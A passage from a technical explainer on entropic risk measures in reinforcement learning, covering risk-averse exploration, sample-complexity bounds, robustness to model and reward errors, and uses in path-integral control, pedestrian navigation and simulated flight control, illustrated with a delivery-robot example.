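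In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, Patel and Ruszczyński (2026) trained an underwater robot that collects data at some points and transmits it from others, with a risk of destruction at every step. Their method samples two possible next states and gives extra weight to the worse one. They tested it in 300 environments the robot had not trained in. When the training simulator was wrong, this weighting improved the average result and reduced the upper semideviation, which measures how much worse than average the bad results are.

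No policy can have a higher mean return than one that maximises it. When a cautious agent gets a higher mean return than a risk-neutral one, either the risk-neutral agent had not finished learning or the test differed from the training environment. The first explanation fits the SARSA result, since the risk term steered exploration towards safer actions. A well-trained cautious controller may still have a lower mean return than a risk-neutral one.

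### Staying at home

Suppose the delivery robot can only take the short route or stay at home for a return of zero. It stays at home once β falls below about −0.136, giving up 8.5 points on average for each trip it refuses. The return from staying at home is certain, so the free energy applies no risk penalty to it. The designer has to include a penalty for inaction in the reward, and it may need to be large. A penalty of 5 points for an undelivered parcel only moves the threshold to about −0.2.

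Discounting can encourage inaction too. In Granados and Pacheco's cliff gridworld, an agent at β = −10 never learned to reach the goal, which they attribute to exploding value estimates. But each move loses 1 point, a fall loses 10, and the discount factor is 0.85, so an agent that wanders forever loses at most 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 points. Wandering forever is therefore better than falling, and even a planner that computed values exactly might stay away from the cliff and never reach the goal.

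### Too cautious to learn

A cautious agent can also miss a good, safe policy by never trying it. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a maze with two paths to a goal. The short path passes a guard who seldom appears but imposes a very high cost when he does. The long path has a fixed cost within the safety limit. A risk-neutral agent took the short path. A risk-averse agent, which had to keep the CVaR of its cost below the limit, should have taken the long path, but it took neither path when the guard appeared rarely enough.

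McCarthy and colleagues think the agent overestimated the cost of the long path. It therefore avoided that path and never collected the data that would have corrected the estimate.

Their solution is a second policy for exploration. For an uncertain action, this policy uses a reward estimate near the top of the plausible range and a cost estimate near the bottom, and it gives more weight to cost when even this optimistic cost estimate exceeds the limit. With this policy, the agent found the long path. The deployed policy is still risk-averse, but during training the agent tries actions whose costs are uncertain, which is much easier to accept in a simulator than on a real robot.

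The same trap exists for the free energy. Suppose the short route's true crash probability is only 0.1%, low enough that the robot should take it at β = −0.1. If the first trip ends in a crash, a learner that averages exp(βX) needs 86 successful trips before its estimate for the short route exceeds the safe route's value of 8. A learner that averages the return itself needs 15. Without some forced exploration, neither learner will try the short route again, because its estimate stays below 8.

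Risk-seeking training has the opposite effect. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a larger positive β typically made a language model explore more and solve more of its training problems. The model's output entropy, a common measure of exploration, was lowest at β = 0 but did not rise consistently with β.

### Why rare failures take so much data

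Even with perfect exploration, a cautious learner can need a huge number of samples. Consider a task with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so that the return X is between 0 and H. Suppose a policy returns H except on a fraction p of runs, when it fails immediately and returns zero. For negative β,

E[exp(βX)] = p + (1 − p) exp(−|β|H)

The first term comes from the failures and the second from the successes. They are about equal when p is exp(−|β|H), so failures with that probability affect the free energy about as much as all the successes together.

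With |β| = 0.5 and H = 20, this probability is about 1 in 22,000. Failures at this rate lower the mean return from 20 to 19.999, but they lower the free energy to 18.61. Doubling the failure rate lowers the free energy to 17.80 and hardly changes the mean. A learner must see some failures to choose between two actions with these failure rates, but it has a 64% chance of seeing none in 10,000 runs with the better action.

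The number of runs depends on how much Y = exp(βX) fluctuates relative to its average. With n runs, and n large, the standard error of the estimated free energy is about

(1/|β|) √(v/n), where v = Var[Y]/E[Y]²

For returns between 0 and H, the largest possible value of v is

(exp(|β|H) − 1)² / (4 exp(|β|H))

This is close to exp(|β|H)/4 and occurs when p is almost exactly exp(−|β|H). In the example, its value is about 5,500, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 2.2 million runs. Estimating a mean return to the same accuracy takes at most 10,000 runs.

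Essakine and Vernade point out that v is the chi-squared divergence (another measure of how much two distributions differ) between the tilted distribution of runs and the real one. The learner samples runs from the real environment, but the free energy depends on the runs that the opponent in the KL formulation would choose. The less these two sets of runs overlap, the more samples the learner needs.

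### How the guarantees improved

Theoretical guarantees bound either regret or sample complexity. Regret is the total value an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. Sample complexity is the number of samples an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

Fei's group published the first regret bounds for the free energy in 2020. According to Essakine and Vernade, these bounds contained a factor of about exp(3|β|H²). With |β| = 0.5 and H = 20, that is roughly 10²⁶⁰, which is too large for the bound to have practical meaning. In 2021 the group switched to Z = exp(βV), which reduced the factor to about exp(|β|H), or 22,000 in the same example.

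Turning regret into sample complexity squares this factor. If the regret after K runs is C√K, the average loss per run is C/√K, and reducing it to ε takes C²/ε² runs. The 2021 result therefore implies a factor of exp(2|β|H), or about 485 million, in the number of runs.

Mortensen and Talebi studied nested risk with discounting, where the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. Their learner has a simulator that it can start from any state and action. With S states and A actions, they proved that any algorithm needs at least about

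SA exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) / (β²ε²)

samples in the worst case, leaving out constants and logarithms. The exponential growth is therefore a property of the problem, and no cleverer algorithm will remove it. But their own algorithm's guarantee had twice the exponent, the same gap that the regret bounds had left.

In May 2026, Essakine and Vernade closed the gap in the exponent for tasks of fixed length. They trace the doubled exponent to a loose bound on the random errors in Z. A small error d in Z changes V by about d/(|β|Z), which is largest when Z takes its minimum value, exp(−|β|H). But samples of exp(βX) fluctuate most when about half of all runs fail, and Z is then near one half. The exp(2|β|H) comes from combining the largest fluctuation with the smallest Z, and these cannot occur together in any real task.

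Their algorithm keeps upper and lower estimates of Z and stops when the gap between them is small relative to Z. Its guarantee matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors and another factor that is close to 1 when ε is small. The lower bound comes from a task in which the agent waits, moves down a tree and takes a final action, after which it earns either 1 per step or nothing. Only one combination of time, branch and action has slightly better odds than the rest. For a risk-averse agent, the probability of earning nothing is about exp(−|β|H), so the learner has to test every combination until it has seen enough of these rare failures.

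The same method halves the exponent in the regret bound. On a test problem with eight states, the algorithm had lower regret than earlier algorithms at every β that Essakine and Vernade tried, and the gap widened as |β| increased.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (October 2026) removed the extra exponent for nested risk as well. They did so by analysing Mortensen and Talebi's existing algorithm more carefully, which showed that its earlier guarantee was loose.

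The table gives the sizes of these bounds for learning the value function, again without constants and logarithms. It assumes 100 state-action pairs, an accuracy of ε = 1, |β| = 0.5 and an effective horizon of 20.

| Bound | Samples |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral learning, upper and lower bound | 800,000 |
| Nested risk, lower bound of Mortensen and Talebi | 8.8 million |
| Nested risk, upper bound of Bahrami and colleagues | 3.5 billion |
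| Nested risk, earlier upper bound of Mortensen and Talebi | 78 trillion |

The new analysis lowers the upper bound by a factor of 22,000, which leaves it 400 times the lower bound, a gap equal to the square of the effective horizon. Nobody knows yet which bound is closer to the true value.

A simulator that can start from any state is often unavailable. In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (November 2026), Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi consider a learner that has only a fixed set of recorded data, as a hospital might. The amount of data it needs has the same exponential factor as with such a simulator. It also grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the optimal policy's actions, so the learner needs a larger dataset if the recorded controller rarely took those actions. Their algorithm compensates for sparse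 data by lowering the estimated reward of actions that are rare in the dataset.

### How hard is an ordinary task?

All these bounds describe the hardest task of a given size, in which the failure probability is set to the value that requires the most data. Most tasks are easier. On the short route at β = −0.5, v is 19 because crashes are common enough to learn about quickly, while the worst case for returns between −20 and 10 is about 817,000. Reaching a standard error of one point therefore takes about 76 trips, compared with more than 3 million in the worst case.

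v is never more than 1/p, where p is the probability of the worst outcome. A task therefore requires exponentially many samples only if it contains exponentially rare failures. In the MuJoCo tests, the danger was noise on every step in a region, which an agent discovers almost as soon as it enters. Those tests therefore don't cover exponentially rare failures, the case that is hard in theory.

Bounds based on the horizon can also exaggerate the difficulty of learning. Essakine and Vernade instead state their bounds in terms of the largest total reward a run can collect. In a task with 1,000 steps and a single reward of 1 at the end, the exponential factor at |β| = 0.5 is exp(0.5), or about 1.6, whereas using the horizon gives exp(500). Their bounds are for problems with finitely many states. They don't establish how much data a neural network needs, since a network can apply what it learned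 in one state to others, correctly or not.

A designer usually doesn't know in advance how rare the worst failure is. If 10,000 runs contain no failure, the failure probability p could be zero or 1 in 22,000. With β = −0.5 and a horizon of 20, the free energy differs by 1.39 points between these two cases. Certifying the free energy to within a point therefore requires more runs or outside knowledge of how the system can fail.

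A designer can avoid this need for extra data with a measure that limits the weight of rare outcomes. CVaR at 5% weights a run by at most 20 times its probability. The simplest form of the measure that Patel and Ruszczyński use is the expected value of the worse of two samples, which at most doubles the weight of any outcome. It can be learned from little data, but it gives the short route a value of 7.08 and the third route, with its one-in-a-thousand return of −1,490, a value of 7.00. The rare disaster that dominates the third route's free energy therefore barely affects this measure.

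## Does risk aversion protect a controller whose model or reward is wrong?

A risk-averse controller has a guaranteed minimum average return even when its model is wrong. The guarantee weakens as the model's error grows, and it disappears if the model rules out something that happens. The guarantee doesn't protect against a wrong reward. A KL penalty on the policy gives some protection against certain kinds of reward error.

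### A guarantee for any alternative model

Let P be the distribution of returns under the controller's model, and let Q be the true distribution. For negative β, the variational identity makes the free energy F the lowest total of expected return and KL penalty that any Q can reach. Rearranging gives

E_Q[X] ≥ F(X; β) − KL(Q‖P)/|β|

The inequality holds for every policy and every Q, so the designer doesn't need to know in which direction the model is wrong.

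Suppose the delivery robot's model gives the short route a crash probability of 0.05, but the true figure is 0.10. The free energy under the model is 3.30. The KL divergence is about 0.021, which at β = −0.1 lowers the guarantee by 0.21, so the robot's average return on this route must be at least 3.09. The actual average is 7, so the guarantee holds but is very loose. The guarantee is exact only when the true distribution equals the tilted distribution, which has a crash probability of 0.51.

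A designer who expects small errors gets a better guarantee from a milder β:

| True crash probability | True mean return | Guarantee, β = −0.025 | Guarantee, β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.50 | 7.83 | 3.30 |
| 0.10 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 3.09 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | −1.18 | 1.05 |
| 0.50 | −5.00 | −25.39 | −5.00 |

In the last row, the guarantee at β = −0.025 is worthless, because even a certain crash returns −20.

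Risk aversion can lead to a good decision even when its guarantee is loose. The safe route returns 8, which is more than the short route's mean if the true crash probability is above 6.7%. Suppose the model puts that probability at 5% but it is really 10%. A risk-neutral robot takes the short route and averages 7, while a robot with β = −0.1 takes the safe route and gets 8. But if the true probability is 1%, the risk-averse robot loses an average of 1.7 points per trip by taking the safe route.

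Noorani and colleagues turn the bound on the mean into a bound on the probability of failure. If no return can exceed R_max, the probability of a return of ξ or less is at most (R_max − m)/(R_max − ξ), where m is the guaranteed lower bound on the mean return. With m = 3.09, the probability of a crash is at most 23%, and the true probability is 10%.

### Soft-robust planning

Robust planning looks for the policy with the best worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities specified by the designer. Soft-robust planning lets an imagined opponent choose any transition probabilities, but penalises the opponent for departing from the model. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) showed that planning with an exponential utility is equivalent to soft-robust planning with a KL penalty.

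Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, proved a similar equivalence for nested risk in discounted tasks. It covers any convex risk measure, each with its own penalty, and the free energy is the case where the penalty is KL(Q‖P)/|β|. Every stationary policy, including the best one, has the same value in the risk-sensitive and soft robust problems. The opponent's best response is also stationary, meaning that it uses the same altered transition probabilities whenever the controller takes a given action in a given state.

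The equivalence makes a robust policy easier to learn, because the learner doesn't have to train an opponent. Zhang and colleagues fit a version of the exponential value function by regression on recorded data from the unaltered system, then derive the robust policy from that function.

A fixed set and a fixed penalty give different kinds of guarantee. If the designer lets the opponent choose any crash probability up to 0.10, the planner values the short route at 7, which is a tight guarantee for every model in the set. If the true probability is 0.11, there is no guarantee. With a fixed penalty, the guarantee covers every crash probability but declines as the true probability gets further from the model's, as the table shows. Zhang and colleagues recommend the penalty when nobody has specified an uncertainty set.

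CVaR belongs with the fixed sets. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, showed that it equals the expected result under the worst modelling errors within a given limit. At the 50% level, for example, the opponent can at most double the probability of any outcome, so the short route's CVaR is 7, the mean it would have if its crash probability were 0.10.

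The protection from a fixed penalty may be small in practice. Zhang and colleagues advise setting |β| on the same scale as 1 − γ, which limits the data their learner needs. If |β| equals 1 − γ and rewards are between 0 and 1, the opponent can multiply the odds of one next state against another by at most e, or about 2.7. If the model puts the probability of failure at some step at 1 in 1,000, the controller plans for at most about 1 in 370, which would not help much if the true probability were 1 in 10.

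### Accidents that the model rules out

If an accident can happen but the model assigns it zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the guarantee is −∞. No value of β can then make the robot allow for the accident.

This situation is common, because a model that estimates probabilities by counting gives zero to anything missing from its data. The designer can add a small probability of a crash by hand, which makes the divergence finite. If the crash probability is 0.1% in the model and 10% in reality, the guarantee at β = −0.1 is 6.14. But the robot still takes the short route, because that route's free energy is 9.81. The robot takes the safe route only if the designer's guess is above about 1.2%, so the decision depends on a number for which there is no data.

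Deterministic models have the same problem in a less obvious form. Noorani and colleagues' CartPole tests used pole lengths that differed from the one in training. For a given state and push, each pole length produces exactly one next state. A different length produces a next state that the training model rules out, so the divergence between complete runs, which their theorem uses, is infinite. (The divergence between the returns alone may be finite, but the designer would have to test the controller on the new pole to find out.)

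The experiment therefore can't confirm the theorem, but over ten training runs the exponential version of REINFORCE learned faster than the ordinary one and performed better when the pole length changed. Both improvements appeared at β = −0.1 and at β = 0.1. A positive β gives an upper bound on the mean return instead of a lower one, so the robustness to pole length probably comes from something other than protection against a pessimistic opponent, perhaps from the faster learning.

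### Errors with a common cause

The KL divergence adds up over independent steps, so one mistake that affects many steps counts as many separate mistakes. Suppose the model gives each of twenty trips an independent 5% chance of a crash, but the bridge is actually rotten and every trip ends in a crash. A certain crash has a divergence of 3.0 from the model, so twenty have a divergence of 60. At β = −0.1, the opponent's penalty for this scenario is 599 points, while the expected return falls by only 570, from 170 to −400, so the opponent would never choose it. The guarantee for this case is a return of about −533, although the robot cannot lose more than 400.

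If the model instead contains a single bridge that is rotten with probability 5%, the same disaster has a divergence of only 3.0 and a penalty of 30, so the opponent makes it almost certain. This is why the free energy of twenty trips is 66 in the first model and −370 in the second. β is the same in both, so a designer who leaves out a common cause cannot rely on β to make up for it.

The opponent can also be too powerful. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, it alters the transitions separately for each state and action, so it can combine errors that no real cause would produce together. For example, it could give a drone a headwind in whichever direction the drone flies, and the controller would then accept a lower return to guard against a wind pattern that cannot occur.

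### Including doubt about the model

One reply to these objections is that the designer can include uncertainty about the model in the planning problem. Hau and colleagues do this in RASR ("risk-averse soft-robust"). The planner starts with a probability for each candidate model, typically from Bayesian inference on data. It then takes the free energy over the chance outcomes within each model, and again over the models, with the same β.

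Hau and colleagues assume that a new model is drawn independently at every step. The two free energies then reduce to one, and the planner solves an ordinary free-energy problem with the average transition probabilities. Suppose the robot initially considers every crash probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, and a test driver then completes n trips on the short route without a crash. The average crash probability is then 1/(n + 2), which stays above zero however many trips the driver completes. A robot with β = −0.1 that plans a single trip takes the short route after 85 such test trips, while a risk-neutral robot does so after 14.

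Because only the average probabilities matter, RASR treats a 5% risk known from a century of data the same as a 5% guess. Its assumption of independent redraws also rules out common causes, so it would value twenty trips over the uncertain bridge as if their crashes were independent. Hau and colleagues leave unknowns that stay fixed during a run to future work. A hazard missing from every candidate model still has a probability of zero.

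On their three benchmark problems, Hau and colleagues also compared RASR with six earlier methods, again scoring policies by EVaR, at the 1% level. RASR had the best score on all three:

| Method | River swimming | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Risk-neutral | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |
| Averse to chance only | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| Averse to model error only (four methods) | 34 to 45 | −8,874 to −8,628 | 257 to 290 |

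In river swimming, the uncertainty about the model is small but has a large effect on the return, and the risk-neutral method did very badly. In the population problem, the uncertainty is large but has little effect, and the methods that guarded only against model error did worse than the risk-neutral one. RASR avoided both failures. But the test environments followed the same kind of model uncertainty that RASR assumes, with independent redraws, so the results don't show how it performs when those assumptions are wrong.

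### When the reward is wrong

Suppose a new shortcut through a garden gives the robot a certain reward of 9, and the safe route gives 8. Each crossing also does 5 points' worth of damage to the flowers, but the designer forgot to include this damage in the reward. The true value of the shortcut is therefore 4, but its free energy is 9 for every β, so the robot takes it on every trip. The guarantee from the KL divergence still holds, but only for the mistaken reward.

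A KL penalty on the policy works differently. According to *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), penalising the policy is equivalent to being uncertain about the reward while knowing the transitions. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which reward errors the penalty covers. Let ρ be the reference policy, let 1/η be the weight on the penalty, and let Δ(s, a) be the amount that an adversary subtracts from the reward for action a in state s. The penalised objective equals the policy's worst return over all Δ that satisfy, in every state,

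Σ ρ(a|s) exp(ηΔ(s, a)) ≤ 1

This follows from the variational identity, with Δ in place of the return. For any policy π, the average of Δ under π is at most KL(π‖ρ)/η plus the free energy of Δ under ρ. The condition makes that free energy zero or less, so the adversary can't take away more than the penalty has already subtracted. The most damaging choice is

Δ(s, a) = (1/η) log[π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)]

Suppose the robot's reference policy is to toss a fair coin between the shortcut and the safe route, and η = 1. The robot then takes the shortcut 73% of the time, and the penalised objective is 8.62. The worst adversary subtracts 0.38 from the shortcut's reward and adds 0.62 to the safe route's. Both routes are then worth 8.62, so the robot has no reason to change its policy.

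In Brekelmans and colleagues' gridworld too, a stronger penalty on the policy protects against larger changes to the reward but lowers the guaranteed return. The agent gets 5 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

The adversary can lower the reward of some actions only if it raises the reward of others in the same state. If every Δ were zero or positive, and at least one were positive, the sum in the condition would exceed 1. A forgotten harm only lowers rewards, so it is never in the covered set for any η. In the garden, the robot's true average return is 5.08, below the 8.62 that the penalised objective would guarantee for a covered error. Subtracting the free energy of Δ under ρ extends the guarantee to any Δ, but here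 it reduces the guaranteed return to 4.31.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) had already proved a more general result for any concave objective, including imitation learning, where there may be no reward. The adversary can choose any reward but incurs a penalty for moving away from the original. For entropy-based methods, this penalty grows exponentially. With η = 1, lowering every reward in one state by 1 point incurs a penalty of 1.7, while lowering them by 5 points incurs a penalty of 147.

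Husain and colleagues also proved that the regularised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward, but this result is weaker than it sounds. In the garden example, that reward makes both routes equally good, so every policy is optimal for it.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies maximum-entropy learning, which adds a bonus for random behaviour instead of a penalty for leaving a reference policy. With a uniform reference, the two have the same optimal policy, but the bonus changes the guarantee. In the garden example, the objective becomes 9.31, which is more than the reward from either route, so the guarantee can't cover the original reward. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that, on this analysis, the policy is robust only to increases in the reward, and therefore recommend the KL form.

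To protect against errors in the transitions, Eysenbach and Levine need a different training reward. They take the logarithm of the original reward, which must be positive, and add a bonus for entering states where the next state is hard to predict. A risk-averse controller would often avoid such states. Computing the bonus requires some knowledge of the dynamics, unless the transitions are equally random everywhere.

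Their experiments show a more practical benefit of random policies. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then placed an obstacle in the way. A standard deterministic policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often avoided it. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the shift in the hole's position that was worst for each policy. Both policies worked with small shifts, only the maximum-entropy policy worked with shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and both failed with larger ones.

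The evidence on wrong rewards is weaker. On four simulated control tasks, the maximum-entropy policies did much better than standard ones under the worst-case reward. But that reward is the original plus −log π(a|s), whose average is the entropy bonus that the maximum-entropy method trains on. The test therefore shows that the method maximises its own objective, but it is little evidence about rewards that omit something important, such as damage to a garden.

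In principle, a designer can make maximum-entropy learning robust to any chosen set of rewards by training on a specially built reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves this by using the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities as the training reward. The designer therefore has to solve the robust problem first, and the resulting policy is only guaranteed to be robust to rewards the designer thought to include in the set.

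A well-chosen reference policy can help even when nobody has foreseen the harm. If the reference policy copies a human driver who crosses the garden on only 1% of trips, then at η = 1 the robot crosses it on 2.7% of trips, although the mistaken reward still favours the shortcut. This protection comes from the driver's habits and weakens as η grows. At η = 10, the robot crosses the garden on more than 99% of trips.

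## How is entropic risk used in robots, vehicles and aircraft?

Free energies have two roles in physical control. Some planners use a free energy to search for good commands, which involves no aversion to risk. Others apply it to events that the robot can't control, such as a pedestrian's next steps, which makes the robot more cautious. Both types usually use model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model to plan a few seconds ahead, carries out the first command, measures the new state and plans again.

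### Path-integral control

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, plans by random search. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, derived it from a KL penalty on the controller's commands. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, describe the form that current learning systems use. At every time step, the controller goes through these stages:

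1. Take the previous plan, shifted forward by one step, and add Gaussian noise to create many variations of it.
2. Simulate each variation with the model and add up its cost S.
3. Give each variation a weight proportional to exp(−S/λ), where the temperature λ is a positive number.
4. Average the variations with these weights to get the new plan.
5. Carry out the first command of the new plan.

Suppose λ = 1 and three variations cost 2, 3 and 6. Their weights are 72%, 27% and 1%. If they begin by steering 10° left, 4° left and 5° right, the weighted average steers the car about 8° left. The method needs no gradients, so the cost can jump at the edge of a track. But if a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, averaging the two swerves steers it straight into the obstacle, unless the random samples happen to be weighted towards one side.

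Williams and colleagues tested MPPI on a real one-fifth-scale vehicle on a dirt track. They recorded more than 1,700 laps and compared MPPI with the cross-entropy method, another sampling-based planner. According to *AutoRally: An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018), MPPI has driven that platform several hundred kilometres. The method clearly works on fast-moving hardware, but these tests provide little evidence about risk aversion, because standard MPPI has none.

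The free energy in MPPI is λ log E[exp(−S/λ)], where the average is over random command sequences. In terms of the return −S, it has a positive β = 1/λ, so the objective is optimistic. This optimism is harmless because the controller chooses the commands. Williams and colleagues use the free energy as a bound on an ordinary objective, the expected cost plus a quadratic penalty on control. Lowering λ concentrates the weight on the lowest-cost command sequences, but it doesn't make the controller more careful about disturbances.

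Simulating random disturbances in stage 2 would not fix this, because lucky runs would get large weights and crashes would get almost no weight. Linearly solvable control overweights lucky outcomes in the same way.

Serra-Gomez and colleagues add a second KL penalty, also for search. A learned policy suggests some of the command sequences, and the penalty keeps that policy close to what the planner does. On simulated benchmarks, intermediate penalties worked better than very weak or very strong ones.

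### A risk-averse racing car

*Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras, 2022) makes MPPI risk-averse by separating the randomness in the sampled commands from the randomness in the disturbances. The controller samples 1,024 command sequences, simulates each one 300 times with random disturbances, and calculates the CVaR of each sequence's cost. If the CVaR exceeds a limit, the controller adds ten times the CVaR to that sequence's cost before computing the weights.

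This penalty nearly excludes any sequence that exceeds the limit. At a limit of 0.6, one of the recommended settings, it adds at least 6 to the sequence's cost, which divides its weight by more than 10 million at the paper's temperature of 0.35. If every sequence exceeds the limit, however, the controller still drives, mostly following the sequences with the lowest total cost.

Yin and colleagues compared the controller with standard MPPI, giving both the same total number of simulated runs. In 100 simulated laps of a narrow track with ten obstacles, the risk-averse controller had 80% fewer collisions and about the same lap time. It also at least halved the collisions under each of three types of noise, including rare sudden jumps. They then ran each controller for ten laps on a real 1/28-scale car. Collisions fell from 20.3 to 9.0 per lap with the risk-averse controller, while the average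 lap time rose from 7.11 to 7.38 seconds.

That is a large improvement for a 4% longer lap, but the car still collided nine times a lap, which is far from safe. A very strict limit made performance worse. Yin and colleagues attribute this to CVaR's inconsistency over time, which also makes it hard to optimise one step at a time.

*Robust Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2021) instead bounds the free energy and checks the bounds in simulation and on hardware. Yin and colleagues object that such a bound has no intuitive meaning as a level of risk.

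### Robots among pedestrians

Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting*, used the free energy itself to control a robot crossing a crowd. A neural network predicts 30 possible futures for the people nearby over the next 4.8 seconds. The robot's cost rises when it strays from the straight line to its goal, and rises steeply near a person. The model treats the robot's own motion as predictable, so all the risk comes from the people. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller searches for the brief change of command that would raise the free energy fastest, weighting each predicted future by exp(|β| × cost).

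The cautious setting, β = −1, was close to worst-case planning over the 30 samples. At this setting, the free energy of 30 equally likely returns is at most log 30, or 3.4 points, above the worst return, which is small compared with the penalty of 100 points per second for standing in the same place as a person. The robot still can't allow for a movement that is missing from the samples. A movement with a probability of 1% has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the 30 samples, although the robot gets new predictions every 0.4 seconds.

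The simulations replayed recordings of real pedestrians, so the pedestrians did not react to the robot. Even at β = 0, the controller was safer and more efficient than the other methods that ran in real time. One of those methods assumes that people share the work of avoiding collisions, and it collided several times in every scene.

Compared with β = 0, the cautious setting reduced the standard deviation of the robot's smallest distance to a person by 11%, 12% and 24% in the three scenes. The 24% reduction came in the densest scene, with 36 to 54 people at once, where the robot could not approach its goal. A smaller spread in distance also does not necessarily mean fewer collisions.

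A simpler simulation, with one person on a collision course with the robot, compared risk aversion with a larger or wider penalty for getting close. The robot gave way more often as β became more negative, meaning more risk-averse. Raising or widening the penalty increased the distance between the robot and the person but had no consistent effect on which of them went first.

The hardware test used a wheeled robot and five people in a room, with five runs per setting. When the predictions ignored how people would react to the robot, the robot was unsafe at β = 0 and too conservative at β = −1. When the predictions included those reactions, there were no collisions at either setting, and β = −1 gave the best average performance. The better predictions therefore seem to have done more to prevent collisions than the risk parameter did. But the sample is small, and even a robot with a 26% chance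 of a collision per run would complete ten runs without one about 5% of the time.

### Iterative linear-exponential-quadratic control

Sampling is one way to handle a complicated machine. Another is to replace the problem with a simpler one that has an exact solution. The iterative linear-exponential-quadratic Gaussian algorithm, or iLEQG, repeats three steps, as Roulet and colleagues describe:

1. Simulate the current plan without noise, then approximate the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic around that path.
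2. Solve the approximate problem as a game against the disturbances, working backwards from the end. (This step fails if β is beyond the point of breakdown.)
3. Move the plan part of the way towards the solution.

Roulet and colleagues show that the algorithm optimises a substitute objective in which random deviations from the path are Gaussian, so it can miss skewed risks such as a rare crash. They also add a penalty for large changes to the plan, which made progress smoother in their experiments.

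The plans were tested in simulation on a pendulum and a two-link robot arm, with a random kick partway through the motion. Averaged over 100 simulations, the risk-averse plans had lower costs than the risk-neutral ones. On the arm, the exact value of β made little difference.

Nishimura, Mehr and colleagues (2020), in *RAT iLQR*, built on this algorithm to avoid fixing β in advance. They note that a robot with too much risk aversion simply freezes in a crowd, and that a β that works in one state may have no finite solution in another. In their method, the designer sets a limit d on the KL divergence between the true noise and the Gaussian model. Whenever it plans, the controller searches for the β that maximises

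F(X; β) − d/|β|

This is the formula for EVaR with d in place of log(1/α), so the best β again depends on how much the return varies. For a Gaussian return and d = 0.5, |β| is 1 when the standard deviation is 1, but 0.2 when it is 5. In the second case, the controller subtracts 5 points from the mean return, whereas a fixed β of −1 would subtract 12.5. Caution therefore grows more slowly than with a fixed β as a crowd becomes less predictable, which should make freezing less likely.

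The designer still has to choose the limit d, and a persistent error uses it up quickly because the error counts at every step. If a person's movement is always two standard deviations from the predicted mean, in the same direction, d must be at least 24 to cover twelve steps. The published demonstration is a simulation in which the robot's predictions of pedestrian motion are wrong.

### An aircraft close to stalling

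In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2023), Seres, Liu and van Kampen of Delft University of Technology used a learned distribution of returns instead of a free energy. Their controllers moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder of a simulated Cessna Citation II research aircraft to follow commanded pitch and roll angles. The critic learned the quantiles of the return, and the risk-averse policy maximised an average weighted towards the low quantiles.

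For a Gaussian return, the Delft setting amounts to subtracting half a standard deviation from the mean. On the delivery robot's short route, it would raise the weight of a crash from 5% to about 13%, giving a value of 6.2. The Delft measure is much less sensitive to rare disasters than the free energy at β = −0.1. On the third route, where one trip in a thousand returns −1,490, the Delft value would be about 2.8, while the free energy is −1,421.

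Seres and colleagues trained ten agents of each type. The baseline was soft actor-critic, which learns only the mean return.

| Agent | Average return | Standard deviation of return | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | −149 | 177 | 12.5 |
| Distributional, risk-neutral | −122 | 32 | 12.4 |
| Distributional, risk-averse | −118 | 31 | 12.0 |

Learning the distribution produced the large gain in consistency, since the risk-neutral agents showed it too. Risk aversion made a difference in a separate test, where the agents were commanded to climb steeply and then, at 60 seconds, to reach a pitch of 45°, which the aircraft could not do without stalling. The risk-neutral agent pulled up further, began to oscillate and lost altitude. The risk-averse agent held the wing at a safe angle to the airflow and kept climbing, but its return was lower because it did not follow the command.

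Seres and colleagues conclude that the risk-averse agents avoid both random and unfamiliar situations. This manoeuvre supports that conclusion, but a critic is not guaranteed to predict a wide spread of returns in states it has rarely visited. In another part of the flight envelope, it could predict a narrow spread around the wrong value.

### Penalties and constraints

Under a risk-averse objective, a large enough reward can still outweigh the risk of a crash. At β = −0.1, the delivery robot avoids the short route when a successful trip earns 10 points, but takes it when a successful trip earns 25, although the crash probability is still 5%. The free energy does limit this trade-off, because an exponential utility flattens out at high returns. If the crash probability is above about 6%, no reward for success makes the short route better than a guaranteed return of 8. But the designer didn't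 choose that limit, and it depends on the alternative. If the other option returned 0 instead of 8, the limit would rise to about 14%.

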